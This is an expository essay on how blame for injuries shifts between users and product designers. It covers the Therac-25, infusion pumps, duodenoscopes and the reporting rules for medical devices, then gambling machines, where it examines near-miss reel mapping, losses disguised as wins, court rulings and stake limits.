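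Before the physicist in Tyler identified the fault, hospitals and AECL had considered several other causes.

| Accident | Early explanation | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | The patient's cancer or a normal reaction to treatment | Overdose, exact fault unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Faulty switch on the turntable | Overdose, probably a software error |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | A heating pad, then "cause unknown" | Overdose, exact fault unknown |
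| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Electric shock | Overdose, race condition during editing |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Overdose | Overdose, race condition during editing |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Overdose, perhaps from a hardware fault | Overdose, a different software error |

AECL denied that the machine could have caused the injuries, and mostly did not blame the operators. When the hospital physicist in Marietta asked whether the beam could reach a patient without being spread out, AECL's engineers took three days to reply that it could not. The company told the hospital in Yakima that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have produced the patient's striped burn. According to the physicist in Tyler, AECL's staff told him after the first accident there that they knew of no other overdoses, although the company had investigated the one in Hamilton.

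AECL's assurances made other explanations more believable. After the Hamilton accident, the company modified the turntable switches and announced that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, even though it could not reproduce the fault. Yakima's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected the machine because of this claim. They had instead X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched her burn.

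The second Tyler patient died three weeks after his treatment. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. AECL then wrote to customers, telling them to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers.

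The last overdose had a different cause. The program added one to a counter each time it checked the machine's set-up, and it checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped the turntable check. An operator in Yakima happened to press "set" at that moment, and his patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine use. The final repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam independently of the software and a separate turntable sensor, which Canadian regulators had requested in November 1985. The Marietta patient and the last victim's family settled their lawsuits, so neither case produced a ruling on whether the machine was defective.

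Leveson and Turner thought "software error" was almost as unhelpful an explanation as "human error". Correcting the software mistake that caused the Tyler accidents would not have prevented the one in Yakima, but an independent interlock could have prevented all of them.

### Misprogrammed drug pumps

Patient-controlled analgesia lets patients press a button to receive a dose of painkiller from a pump, up to a limit that a nurse has entered. *Programming errors contribute to death from patient-controlled analgesia* (Vicente et al., 2003) describes the case of a 19-year-old woman who died after a caesarean section. Her doctors had ordered 2 mg doses of morphine, up to 30 mg in four hours. The hospital had run out of cassettes with 1 mg of morphine per millilitre, so the nurse used one with 5 mg per millilitre. The evidence suggested that someone had entered the weaker concentration into the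 pump. If so, the pump would have delivered 2 millilitres for each dose, or 10 mg of morphine, and allowed up to 150 mg in four hours.

Vicente and colleagues estimated that programming errors with this pump model had killed between 65 and 667 people. The manufacturer told them that about 22 million patients had used it, which puts the risk of death between 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of deaths hospitals and manufacturers report. The high estimate assumes eight known deaths and that only 1.2% of deaths reached the database, while the low estimate assumes five known deaths and a reporting rate of 7.7%. The estimate is good evidence that the deaths were not a single nurse's lapse, but it is too uncertain to rank this pump against others.

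Errors are much more common than deaths. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* cites a study of 82,698 young surgical patients in which 0.19% of cases involved a device-related error, usually misprogramming. About 63% of the patients in those cases had an adverse outcome, such as nausea, itching or poor pain relief. In an earlier experiment, Lin, Vicente and Doyle (2001) asked nurses to program a pump using both a commercial interface and their own redesign of it. The nurses made errors in drug concentration only with the commercial interface. The experiment was small, but because the same nurses used both interfaces, it directly tested whether the design contributed to errors.

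The FDA came to a similar view of infusion pumps in general, which deliver drugs and fluids at a set rate. It received about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 to 2009, according to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in those years, 14 of them in Class I, the most serious category. The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010), though a report does not establish that the pump caused the death.

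Some pumps registered one key press as two, turning a 0 into 00. Others did not make clear whether the nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The FDA accepted that users made some of the errors but concluded that poor design caused many of the problems or contributed to users' mistakes. It asked manufacturers for more evidence about their designs, including tests in the settings where people would use the pumps. It also ordered Baxter to recall and destroy about 200,000 of its Colleague pumps, as Medical Device Network reported.

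### Use error and abnormal use

Engineers had meanwhile replaced the term "user error" with "use error." The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards, published IEC 62366 on the usability of medical devices in 2007 and revised it in 2015. The standard defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. It avoids "user error" because the user is often not the only cause. The FDA adopted similar language in its 2016 guidance.

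Calling a nurse's mistake a use error also means that the manufacturer has to look for its cause and consider redesigning the device. The guidance ranks removing a hazard through design first, adding a guard or alarm second, and relying on instructions and training third. By this standard, AECL's letter about the "up" key was a poor remedy.

Both documents place "abnormal use" outside these duties. Under IEC 62366, this means a deliberate act or omission that goes against normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably do more to control through the interface. A nurse who tampers with a pump to steal opioids is a clear example. A nurse who dismisses an alarm because it sounds falsely all day also acts deliberately, but a better alarm might change her behaviour, so the manufacturer cannot so easily classify this as abnormal use. The Therac-25 operators who pressed the key to continue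 were in a similar position. The boundary resembles the legal idea of foreseeable misuse, although a technical standard does not decide who is liable.

The FDA's guidance recommends a final test with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Participants perform the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and researchers ask them about any difficulties. The test works well for common mistakes. If 10% of nurses would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 will make it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. For a mistake that 1 nurse in 1,000 would make, the chance is only about 1.5%, so manufacturers and regulators still need reports from hospitals to discover rare mistakes.

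### Contaminated duodenoscopes

Hospitals clean and reuse duodenoscopes, the flexible tubes that doctors pass down a patient's throat to examine and treat the bile and pancreatic ducts. The small lever at the tip, which steers instruments, is hard to disinfect, as MD+DI explained. In 2010 Olympus, which dominated the American market, introduced a model that sealed the channel for the lever's wire to keep bacteria out.

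When patients caught drug-resistant infections, investigators looked for mistakes in cleaning, and Olympus maintained that its duodenoscopes were safe if hospitals cleaned them properly. But Epstein and colleagues (2014) investigated an outbreak at an Illinois hospital that used another company's duodenoscopes, and found no lapse in cleaning. After the hospital began sterilising the scopes with gas, the investigators identified no new cases linked to the devices. These findings made it harder to blame careless staff and suggested that the problem was not limited to Olympus.

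*Preventable Tragedies*, published in January 2016 by Democratic staff of the US Senate's health committee, linked closed-channel duodenoscopes to at least 25 outbreaks that sickened at least 250 people worldwide between 2012 and spring 2015. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016) pointed to an even larger problem. The Senate staff also criticised hospitals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016), none of the 16 or more American hospitals with outbreaks appeared to have properly filed the required federal report. At least 195 American patients had been infected by the time the FDA warned hospitals in February 2015.

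One of the largest outbreaks was at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, where investigators linked 39 infections to Olympus scopes. Eighteen of the patients died, though the hospital said they had other serious illnesses. Theresa Bigler, whose husband Richard had pancreatic cancer and died in 2013 after one of these infections, sued Olympus. The hospital joined her suit, and Olympus told the jury that the hospital had not followed the company's cleaning instructions.

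In July 2017, the jury divided the blame, as KFF Health News' *Scope Maker Olympus Hit With $6.6 Million Verdict In Superbug Outbreak Case* reported. The jurors found the scope's design reasonably safe but said Olympus had failed to give adequate warnings or instructions. That failure had harmed the hospital but was not the proximate cause of Bigler's death, according to Expert Institute's *Medical Device Company Ordered to Pay $6.6 Million in “Superbug” Infection Case*. The jurors also found the hospital negligent. The hospital had to pay the family $1 million, and Olympus had to pay the hospital $6.6 million. The hospital's losses were $25.4 million, but its own negligence reduced the award by about three-quarters.

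Judge Steve Rosen ordered a new trial in January 2018 because Olympus had not properly disclosed internal emails written in Japanese. KFF Health News' *Judge Orders New Olympus Trial Over Superbug Death* quotes the emails. In 2008, two years before the scope went on sale, a nurse who tried a prototype in Oslo questioned whether staff could clean inside the tip. An Olympus executive replied to colleagues that he did not want to promote a special brush because it would weaken the company's claim that the scope was easy to clean. The emails show that some employees had early warning of a cleaning problem but do not establish that the design infected Bigler. Olympus said it had complied with the disclosure rules and would appeal. It also said, KIRO 7 reported, that the hospital's own data contradicted the claim of a defect.

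The FDA increasingly treated the problem as one of design. In 2019 it advised hospitals to start replacing duodenoscopes with fixed tip caps, and the three main manufacturers agreed to withdraw them. In 2022 it told hospitals to finish switching to scopes that were fully disposable or had disposable parts. Early results for one newer model showed contamination in 0.5% of samples, compared with up to 6% for older models, according to the American College of Physicians' *Use duodenoscopes that are fully disposable or have disposable components, FDA recommends* (2022). Careless cleaning alone is a hard way to explain so large a difference, although the samples measured contamination rather than infection.

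### Public and hidden reports

In 1985 American hospitals did not have to tell the FDA or the manufacturer about injuries from devices. Manufacturers had to report injuries to the FDA, but AECL apparently did not report the Marietta overdose until after the accidents in Tyler. A government study that Leveson and Turner cite found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices in hospitals. Congress extended the reporting requirement to hospitals in 1990. Manufacturers now generally have 30 days to report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction. The regulation still uses the phrase "user error", but it lists user error among the events to report, so a company cannot leave out a death simply because it blames the nurse.

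Breaking this rule can be a crime. In December 2018 Olympus pleaded guilty to failing to file required reports on infections at three places in Europe in 2012 and 2013 (Loeb & Loeb, 2019). The company paid an $80 million fine and forfeited $5 million. Hisao Yabe, the former executive who admitted responsibility, received a year's probation and a $5,000 fine, according to Medtech Insight's *Adverse-Event Reporting Failure Leads To Guilty Plea For Olympus, Exec*. The company's penalty was far larger than the $6.6 million verdict, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the scope's design was defective.

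The FDA publishes reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Anyone can search it, but it cannot show how dangerous a device is. Many incidents go unreported, some appear more than once, and the FDA does not verify every account. MAUDE also does not record how often people use each device. A pump with 100 reports in 10 million uses could be safer than one with 10 reports in 10,000 uses.

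Until 2019, MAUDE also lacked millions of reports that the FDA already had. The agency had allowed some manufacturers to submit periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports. It regarded these "alternative summary reports" as an efficient way to handle routine events, but it did not put them in the public database. In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that for surgical staplers in 2016, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who searched MAUDE after a stapler failed could reasonably have concluded that the failure was unusual and that the mistake was her own.

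The FDA ended the programme that year and released about 5.7 million reports dating back to 1999. In 2021 it placed staplers for internal use in a stricter regulatory class. Manufacturers can still summarise some malfunctions, but those summaries now go into MAUDE.

### The manufacturers' case

Manufacturers can reasonably argue that not every harmful mistake reflects a bad design. *Precision and reliability study of hospital infusion pumps* cites an analysis of 1,538 medication incidents in which most technology-related errors involved human interaction rather than a purely technical fault. Common causes included inadequate hospital procedures and staff not following procedures. But problems at the interface between user and equipment, which manufacturers can correct, were also common.

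Training was central to *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*. In 2008 a surgeon in Washington state removed Fred Taylor's prostate with Intuitive's da Vinci robot, in the surgeon's first such operation without supervision. Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose simple cases early on and to avoid obese patients. Taylor was severely obese, and he suffered serious complications. His family argued that Intuitive's training was inadequate, but in 2013 a jury decided for the company. The state's highest court ordered a new trial in 2017 because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The surgeon's inexperience persuasively explains the injury, but the court's reasoning was that a better-informed hospital might have kept him from operating alone.

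Federal preemption, under which federal law overrides state law, gives some manufacturers a much broader defence. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's coronary artery to ten atmospheres, although the label set a limit of eight and advised against using the catheter in arteries like his. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He and his wife argued that the design and labelling were defective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled against them by eight votes to one without deciding whether the doctor or the catheter was at fault. The FDA had approved the catheter after a detailed safety review, and federal law bars states from imposing requirements that differ from those set in that review.

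Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a jury sees the patient whom a device has injured but not the patients it has helped, while the FDA has to consider both. His argument is serious, since a slightly riskier catheter may prevent more deaths than it causes. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients from dangerous devices and was unlikely to have removed their right to compensation without saying so. The argument for preemption also depends on the FDA learning about problems after approval, and the hidden reports give reason to doubt that it does.

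The *Riegel* ruling covers only a minority of devices. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices through its detailed review and allowed 3,148 onto the market through a quicker process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The Therac-25 went through the quicker process, as do duodenoscopes and most infusion pumps. Manufacturers of such devices usually cannot rely on *Riegel*. Patients can sue even over a device that passed the detailed review if the manufacturer breached an FDA requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

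### Pumps and quality rules in 2025 and 2026

The FDA later wrote that it had successfully carried out its 2010 plan for infusion pumps, but serious problems continued. In 2025 it issued an alert that Baxter's Novum IQ pump could deliver too little of a drug under some conditions. Baxter had reported 79 serious injuries and two deaths associated with the problem. The company left the pumps in hospitals and gave staff instructions for reducing the risk, so for a time patients' safety depended partly on nurses remembering extra steps.

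In February 2026, new FDA quality rules took effect that incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers. Under the standard, a company designing a device must define its usability requirements. The previous rules already required designs to address the needs of users and patients, so the change is modest. But an inspector can now cite a rule that lists usability alongside performance and safety.

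## Gambling machines: the problem gambler and the machine, 1980 to today

Device engineers stopped using the phrase "user error", but in gambling, doctors, companies and governments focused on the user for decades. Most slot machine players do not ruin themselves, so it seemed natural to look for the cause of ruinous losses in the few who do.

### The diagnosis

In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association added pathological gambling to DSM-III, the third edition of its diagnostic manual. The manual defined the condition by loss of control and by damage to a person's family, private life or work, as *Episodic and Binge Gambling* explains. The psychiatrist Robert Custer, who had opened an inpatient programme for gamblers at an Ohio veterans' hospital in 1972, had campaigned for the change. The diagnosis gave doctors a recognised condition to treat and gamblers an alternative to the view that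 they were weak or dishonest.

Later editions brought the condition closer to drug addiction. The 1987 revision borrowed from the criteria for drug dependence, treating the need to bet more for the same excitement as the equivalent of tolerance. In 2013 DSM-5 renamed the condition gambling disorder and moved it from the impulse-control disorders to the addictions. This was the first time psychiatrists had officially classed a behaviour as an addiction, according to *Component Model of Addiction Treatment*. The manual also reduced the number of criteria needed for a diagnosis from five to four, as *Video Game Addiction in Gambling Disorder* notes. The World Health Organization made a similar change in the eleventh edition of its own classification, according to *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11*.

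The criteria for gambling disorder describe the gambler's behaviour and feelings, not the game. People who lose control at a slot machine can receive the same diagnosis as those who do so at a card table, so a count of patients does not show whether one product is more dangerous than another.

Hancock and Smith (2017) argue in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)* that gambling companies encouraged a focus on treating problem gamblers because treatment threatened their income less than prevention did. They point to the National Center for Responsible Gaming, an industry-funded American body that prioritized research on the brains and genes of "disordered" gamblers. That research could still be sound, but it may have left few people studying the machines.

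### The Reno model

The psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer proposed the Reno model in *A science-based framework for responsible gambling* (2004). It became the best-known statement of responsible gambling, the policy of relying on gamblers to make informed choices and control themselves, with help for those who lose control. In Hancock and Smith's summary, the model treats gambling as legal entertainment whose social benefits exceed its costs, though it may harm a small number of players. Under the model, programmes should mainly target problem gamblers and people at high risk. Individuals make the final decision to gamble and need to know how the games work. Companies must not knowingly exploit vulnerable people, but protective measures should not spoil recreational gamblers' enjoyment.

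Governments and gambling companies supported the round-table meetings that produced the model. The researchers who proposed it prepared a sequel for the Australian Gaming Council, an industry body, in which they attributed excessive gambling to "poor decision-making and/or ill-informed choices". Blaszczynski has disclosed funding from sources including Crown, which runs Melbourne's casino, and Aristocrat, which makes gambling machines. Shaffer and his research group have received money from the betting company DraftKings, among others. This funding is a reason to check how much the companies had to do under the model, though it does not prove the model wrong.

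Hancock and Smith think it required too little of gambling companies, whose main task was to supply information. They argue that information is of limited use to people who have already lost control at a machine. They would replace voluntary industry codes with binding standards, outside monitoring and a duty of care towards customers. They do not oppose gambling, and they accept that gamblers bear responsibility for what they do.

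Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer reply that critics have misread their Reno model. They say that under the model, governments had the final responsibility for protecting consumers and companies were required to reduce harm. They define "responsible gambling" as the outcome in which people gamble within their means, and argue that critics should look at least as hard at the governments that write the rules as at the companies. *Extending the RENO Model* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues, 2016) likewise presents the principles as a guide for companies, health services and governments. This is a fair defence of the 2004 paper but a weaker defence of their later work, because in 2011 they and others wrote that, once informed, "gamblers assume the burden of gambling responsibly".

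*Much Ado About Nothing?*, a review of how staff in gambling venues try to help customers, reports that many countries adopted non-binding strategies based on the model. It found that staff mostly help people who already show obvious signs of losing control, and that there is little evidence that this works. In Britain, the Senet Group, which the industry founded and funded, ran a campaign with the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop". Van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues (2021) trace the campaign's history in *When the Fun Stops, Stop*. Philip Newall and colleagues later tested the slogan in online betting experiments and found that it did not make people bet less.

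Even if gambling harms only a small number of players, those players may supply much of the revenue. In 2010 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gambling machines but only about 15% of weekly players. Its estimates of their share of spending ranged from 22% to 60% because they relied on surveys, and people report their gambling losses poorly. Even at 22%, companies would lose more than a fifth of their machine revenue if every problem gambler stopped. The commission recommended a maximum bet of A$1 and a system for gamblers to set limits in advance. Hancock and Smith report that governments carried out neither recommendation.

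### How a machine produces near misses

Early slot machines had three mechanical reels with ten symbols each. With one jackpot symbol per reel, the chance of a jackpot was 1 in 1,000. To offer a bigger prize, a manufacturer needed longer odds, which required larger reels or more of them. In 1984 the engineer Inge Telnaes patented a different solution, called virtual reel mapping. A computer picks a number at random, and a table assigns each number to a stop on the reel. The designer can assign many numbers to one stop and a single number to another.

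Suppose a reel has 20 stops, one of which is a jackpot symbol with a blank on either side. The computer picks one of 64 numbers. The designer assigns one number to the jackpot symbol, six to each of those two blanks, and three to each of the other 17 stops. The table compares three such reels with three ordinary ones on which every stop is equally likely. A near miss means two reels stop on the jackpot symbol and the third stops one place away.

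| Outcome | Ordinary reels | Mapped reels |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol on the line, one reel | 5% | 1.6% |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below the line, one reel | 10% | 18.8% |
| Jackpot on all three reels | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 262,144 |
| Near misses for every jackpot | 6 | 36 |

On the mapped reels, the gambler sees the jackpot symbol in the window more often than on ordinary reels but wins the jackpot about 33 times less often. In the late 1980s Nevada's regulators banned one manufacturer's software that rearranged losing spins to look like near misses, but they allowed virtual reel mapping, in which each reel still stops at random.

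Australian rules require video machines to display symbols in the order in which they appear on the programmed reel, but a designer can put different numbers of a symbol on each reel. The Federal Court of Australia's *Guy v Crown Melbourne Limited (No 2)* (2018) describes how Aristocrat's popular Dolphin Treasure does this. In one version, the first four reels have 30 stops each and the fifth has 44. To win with the symbol "10", a gambler needs it on at least the first three reels. It appears twice on the first reel, once on the second and six times on the third.

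Leaving aside a wild card that can stand in for other symbols, the chance of three "10"s on any one line is (2 × 1 × 6)/30³, or 1 in 2,250. If each reel had three "10"s, it would be 1 in 1,000. On the actual reels, a "10" appears on the first and third reels but not the second 29 times for every win, compared with 9 times if the symbols were spread evenly. This arrangement makes more of the losses look like near misses, but it need not make the machine more expensive to play, because the manufacturer can adjust the prizes to set the average return.

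In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) studied how people respond to near misses on a simplified slot machine. Participants found near misses less pleasant than clear losses, yet wanted to play more after them, though only when they had arranged the gamble themselves. Brain scans showed that near misses activated parts of the striatum and insula that also responded to winning money. The insula response was stronger in people who scored higher on a questionnaire about gambling.

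Other researchers have mostly found that near misses excite gamblers. In *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, 10 of 11 studies found large skin responses to near misses. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* cites experiments in which people played longer when about 30% of outcomes were near misses, but reports mixed results on whether the skin response to a near miss is larger than the response to a win or a clear loss. These short experiments provide good evidence that near misses encourage another bet, but much weaker evidence about who will develop a disorder over several years.

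### Losses disguised as wins

Dolphin Treasure lets a gambler bet on up to 20 lines at once. In an example from the *Guy* judgment, the gambler bets 3 credits on each of 10 lines, or 30 credits in total. Three jacks on one line pay 15 credits. The gambler has lost 15 credits, but the machine records a "win" and marks it with lights and sounds.

Dixon and colleagues called such outcomes "losses disguised as wins" in 2010. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly with excitement, in people new to slot machines. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* reports that the response to disguised losses matched the response to real wins, and that both were stronger than the response to ordinary losses. The effect could be large, because gamblers tend to bet on every available line, and those who do get more disguised losses than real wins.

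The sounds are part of the cause. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) had people play a realistic simulator that followed disguised losses with either the usual winning sounds or a negative sound. With the negative sound, players' pauses before the next spin were closer to their pauses after ordinary losses, and they gave lower estimates of how often they had won. Like the nurses who made fewer mistakes on a redesigned drug pump, the same people behaved differently when the product changed.

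### Speed and the "zone"

The law in Victoria requires at least 2.14 seconds between spins at the casino, which allows almost 1,700 spins an hour. At 5 seconds a spin, a gambler who bets A$1 each time bets A$720 an hour. One Dolphin Treasure machine had a "theoretical return to player" of 87.97%, so the average loss at that pace would be about A$87 an hour. The percentage applies to every bet, including bets made with earlier winnings, so a gambler who puts in A$100 and rebets any winnings would be wrong to expect to leave with A$88.

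The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied the effects of this speed in Las Vegas. *Addiction by Design* (2012) draws on about 15 years of her research, including interviews with gamblers and with the people who designed and managed the machines. Many heavy gamblers told her they no longer played mainly to win. They wanted to stay in the "machine zone", a state of absorption in which time, money and other people stopped mattering. They welcomed a big win because it paid for more play. Designers and casino managers worked to increase "time on device" with comfortable seats, faster play and fewer reasons to pause. Social media companies later used infinite scroll to remove pauses, too.

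Gamblers who testified in *Guy* gave similar accounts. Robert Ingmire, who estimated his losses at A$360,000, said that money became meaningless and that even waiting to collect his winnings felt inconvenient. Several witnesses had begun to gamble more when their lives were stressful, and some said they used the machines to escape. These accounts fit both explanations, since a person may already be distressed and the machine may be a very effective way to avoid that distress. Neither Schüll's interviews nor the testimony can show how many gamblers have this experience.

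### Kephart and the duty to exclude oneself

American judges mostly refused to make casinos pay. In March 2006 Genevieve Kephart travelled from Tennessee to Caesars' riverboat casino in Indiana, which had offered her free transport, a room, food and alcohol. She lost $125,000 in one night, using six cheques that the casino had supplied on credit. When the cheques bounced, Caesars sued her. She countersued for damages, alleging that Caesars had knowingly taken advantage of her pathological gambling.

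In *Caesars Riverboat Casino, LLC v. Genevieve M. Kephart* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court's majority dismissed Kephart's countersuit without a trial, though she could still dispute the debt. Justice Rucker reasoned that the legislature had replaced any duty of care casinos might owe a gambler like her with detailed regulation, including a list that gamblers could join to bar themselves from casinos. He took this list as a sign that legislators wanted pathological gamblers to take responsibility for protecting themselves. He did not decide whether casinos would ordinarily owe such a duty.

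Justice Dickson dissented. He thought the business owed her the ordinary duty to take reasonable care of its customers, and that a jury could consider her failure to join the list when dividing the blame between them, an approach known as comparative fault. The majority's reading made the list a complete defence.

Gamblers who had tried to exclude themselves also lost in court. Mark Merrill, a compulsive gambler, had asked another Indiana casino to evict him if he came back, and sued it for letting him gamble. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2003. It reasoned that any duty the casino had was to the state, not to him, according to the state appeals court's opinion in *Kephart*, published by FindLaw. Gambling and the Law's *Compulsive Gamblers Lose Again, In Court* reported that two other courts also ruled for casinos in the first three months of that year. After *Merrill* and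 *Kephart*, an Indiana gambler had little prospect of compensation whether or not he had used the self-exclusion list, although the state could punish a casino that ignored it.

### Kakavas and the meaning of choice

Harry Kakavas lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat, a card game, at Crown's Melbourne casino between June 2005 and August 2006. His case set the standard that Australian judges later applied to gambling machines. Crown knew that a psychologist had treated him for gambling problems in the 1990s. Kakavas had also been imprisoned for a fraud that he said had paid for his gambling. In 2004 Crown's executives learned that he was losing money in Las Vegas, and they contacted him.

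Crown asked for a professional opinion that he no longer had a gambling problem. When his former psychologist declined to provide one, a senior Crown officer urged him to "try any psychologist". Another psychologist wrote that she could not assess whether he was fit to return, but passed on his assurance that he had overcome his problem. Crown let him back in and offered him incentives, including rebates on his losses and use of its corporate jet.

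Kakavas sued Crown for unconscionable conduct. Under this doctrine, a court can undo a transaction if one party had a special disadvantage that seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests, and the other unfairly exploited it. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia rejected his claim. They reasoned that even if he could not stop once at the table, he had repeatedly chosen to go there when calm. He had stayed away when it suited him, had excluded himself from casinos before, and would probably have gambled elsewhere if Crown had turned him away. He had also presented himself as a wealthy businessman who could afford to lose.

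The judges limited their reasoning somewhat, saying a court could sensibly speak of victimisation if a casino invited a widowed pensioner to cash her pension cheque and gamble the proceeds, or if a gambler was plainly drunk, senile or very young. But Robinson, in *The Conscience of the King*, argues that the ruling effectively restricts relief for exploited people.

Kakavas's absences from the casino are evidence that he had some control. But people diagnosed with gambling disorder have impaired control, and most of them can still plan a journey or borrow money. If planning a visit counts against a claim of special disadvantage, few people with the disorder could succeed with such a claim.

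### Guy and the design of the machine

Shonica Guy, a former gambler who had gone bankrupt, tried to shift the focus from the gambler to the machine. She sued Crown and Aristocrat over the 38 Dolphin Treasure machines at Crown's Melbourne casino. Her lawyers argued that the uneven reels and the return-to-player figure misled gamblers about their chances, and that these features, together with the disguised losses, exploited people vulnerable to addiction. She did not seek compensation for her own losses.

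In 2018 Justice Debra Mortimer dismissed the case. No witness testified that the reels or the return-to-player percentage had misled them, and there was no survey of gamblers. She thought an ordinary gambler does not analyse reels or probabilities and knows, at some level, that the machine will come out ahead. She did not find the percentage misleading, though it might confuse people.

The claim of exploitation failed for other reasons. Guy's lawyers had not identified anyone whom Crown had exploited at one of the 38 machines. Ladouceur, who co-wrote the Reno model, and Lia Nower, both experts for Aristocrat, told the court that people with gambling disorder still act voluntarily and can judge their own interests. The judge accepted this and also gave weight to regulators' approval of the machine with all of the disputed features. Like *Riegel*, the catheter case, the ruling shows how official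 approval can protect a manufacturer, although here approval was only part of the reasoning.

Guy's main expert on addiction, Murat Yücel, had copied parts of his report from other authors without attribution, and the judge disregarded all of his evidence. She declined to decide whether gambling machines contribute to addiction, and called the research a new field. *Guy* is therefore a precedent about what plaintiffs must prove, and only weak evidence that the machines are harmless.

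Crown had told the court that its staff watched for 13 signs of trouble, including gambling for long periods without a break, and the judge relied on that evidence. In 2021 a royal commission led by former judge Ray Finkelstein rejected Crown's claim to have a world-leading approach to problem gambling. The next year Victoria's gambling regulator fined Crown A$120 million, partly because it had let people gamble for very long periods without intervening. The regulator did not have to prove that any machine was defective or that any gambler was incapable of choosing.

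### Norway removes its machines

Norway took a more drastic approach. In 2006 it banned banknote acceptors, so that gamblers had to use coins. Hansen and Rossow surveyed about 60,000 adolescents before and after the ban. The frequency of slot-machine gambling and the proportion of problem gamblers each fell by 20%, and the proportion who played often fell by 26%, according to *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that the decrease was largest among those who gambled at least 80 times a year. This suggests that not all of these heavy gamblers had a fixed compulsion, because a minor inconvenience should have little effect on people who do.

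In July 2007 Norway removed all its slot machines. It later allowed a state company to introduce less attractive ones that required a personal card and limited losses. Lund found that participation then fell in almost every form of gambling except internet gambling. According to *Using the Synthetic Control Method*, Bu and Skutle found that gamblers in treatment played slot machines less but turned more to sports betting and internet gambling. Some people therefore changed products, but Lund's results suggest that many did not.

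By 2015 Norwegian 16-year-olds were less likely to play slots than those in any other Nordic country, according to *Gambling among 16-year-olds and associated covariates*. Norway had also raised the legal age from 16 to 18, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the removal of slot machines.

Smaller cuts in supply may achieve little. South Australia removed 2,168 machines but left many others, and gambling revenue rose. In a survey of 400 gamblers, only 7.5% said they had changed their behaviour. Gamblers can usually switch to another machine when one is removed. An experiment with real machines also found no effect from limiting banknote acceptors to $20 notes, perhaps because a $20 note still buys a long session.

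### Britain limits stakes and design

British regulators restricted the size of bets and the features of games. Customers in betting shops could bet £100 every 20 seconds on fixed-odds betting terminals, which offered games such as roulette. Betting companies warned that a lower limit would lead to shop closures and job losses. After the limit fell, William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops. Spending on the terminals' high-stakes games fell sharply, but some of it moved to other games in the same shops.

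| In force from | Product | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Fixed-odds betting terminals | Maximum stake falls from £100 to £2 |
| October 2021 | Online slots | At least 2.5 seconds a spin, no automatic play, and no winning sounds or images when the payout does not exceed the stake |
| April 2025 | Online slots | Maximum stake of £5 |
| May 2025 | Online slots | Maximum stake of £2 for people aged 18 to 24 |

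The 2021 rules prohibit games from celebrating a payout smaller than the bet as a win, a feature Guy had challenged in the case she lost in 2018. Regulators could act on laboratory evidence that the feature misleads players in general, whereas Guy had to prove that Crown had exploited people at particular machines. The rules also protect gamblers who have never been diagnosed or asked for help. But they still let people play for many hours, so a low stake slows losses without capping the total.

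### Betting on a phone

In October 2024 the Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling, an international group of researchers, estimated that about 80 million adults worldwide had gambling disorder or problematic gambling, and that the disorder might affect 15.8% of adults who used online casinos or slots and 8.9% of those who bet on sports. These figures don show how much of the harm the products cause and how much is due to heavy gamblers choosing them. The commission nevertheless urged governments to regulate products and marketing as a matter of public health, and to stop relying on individual responsibility.

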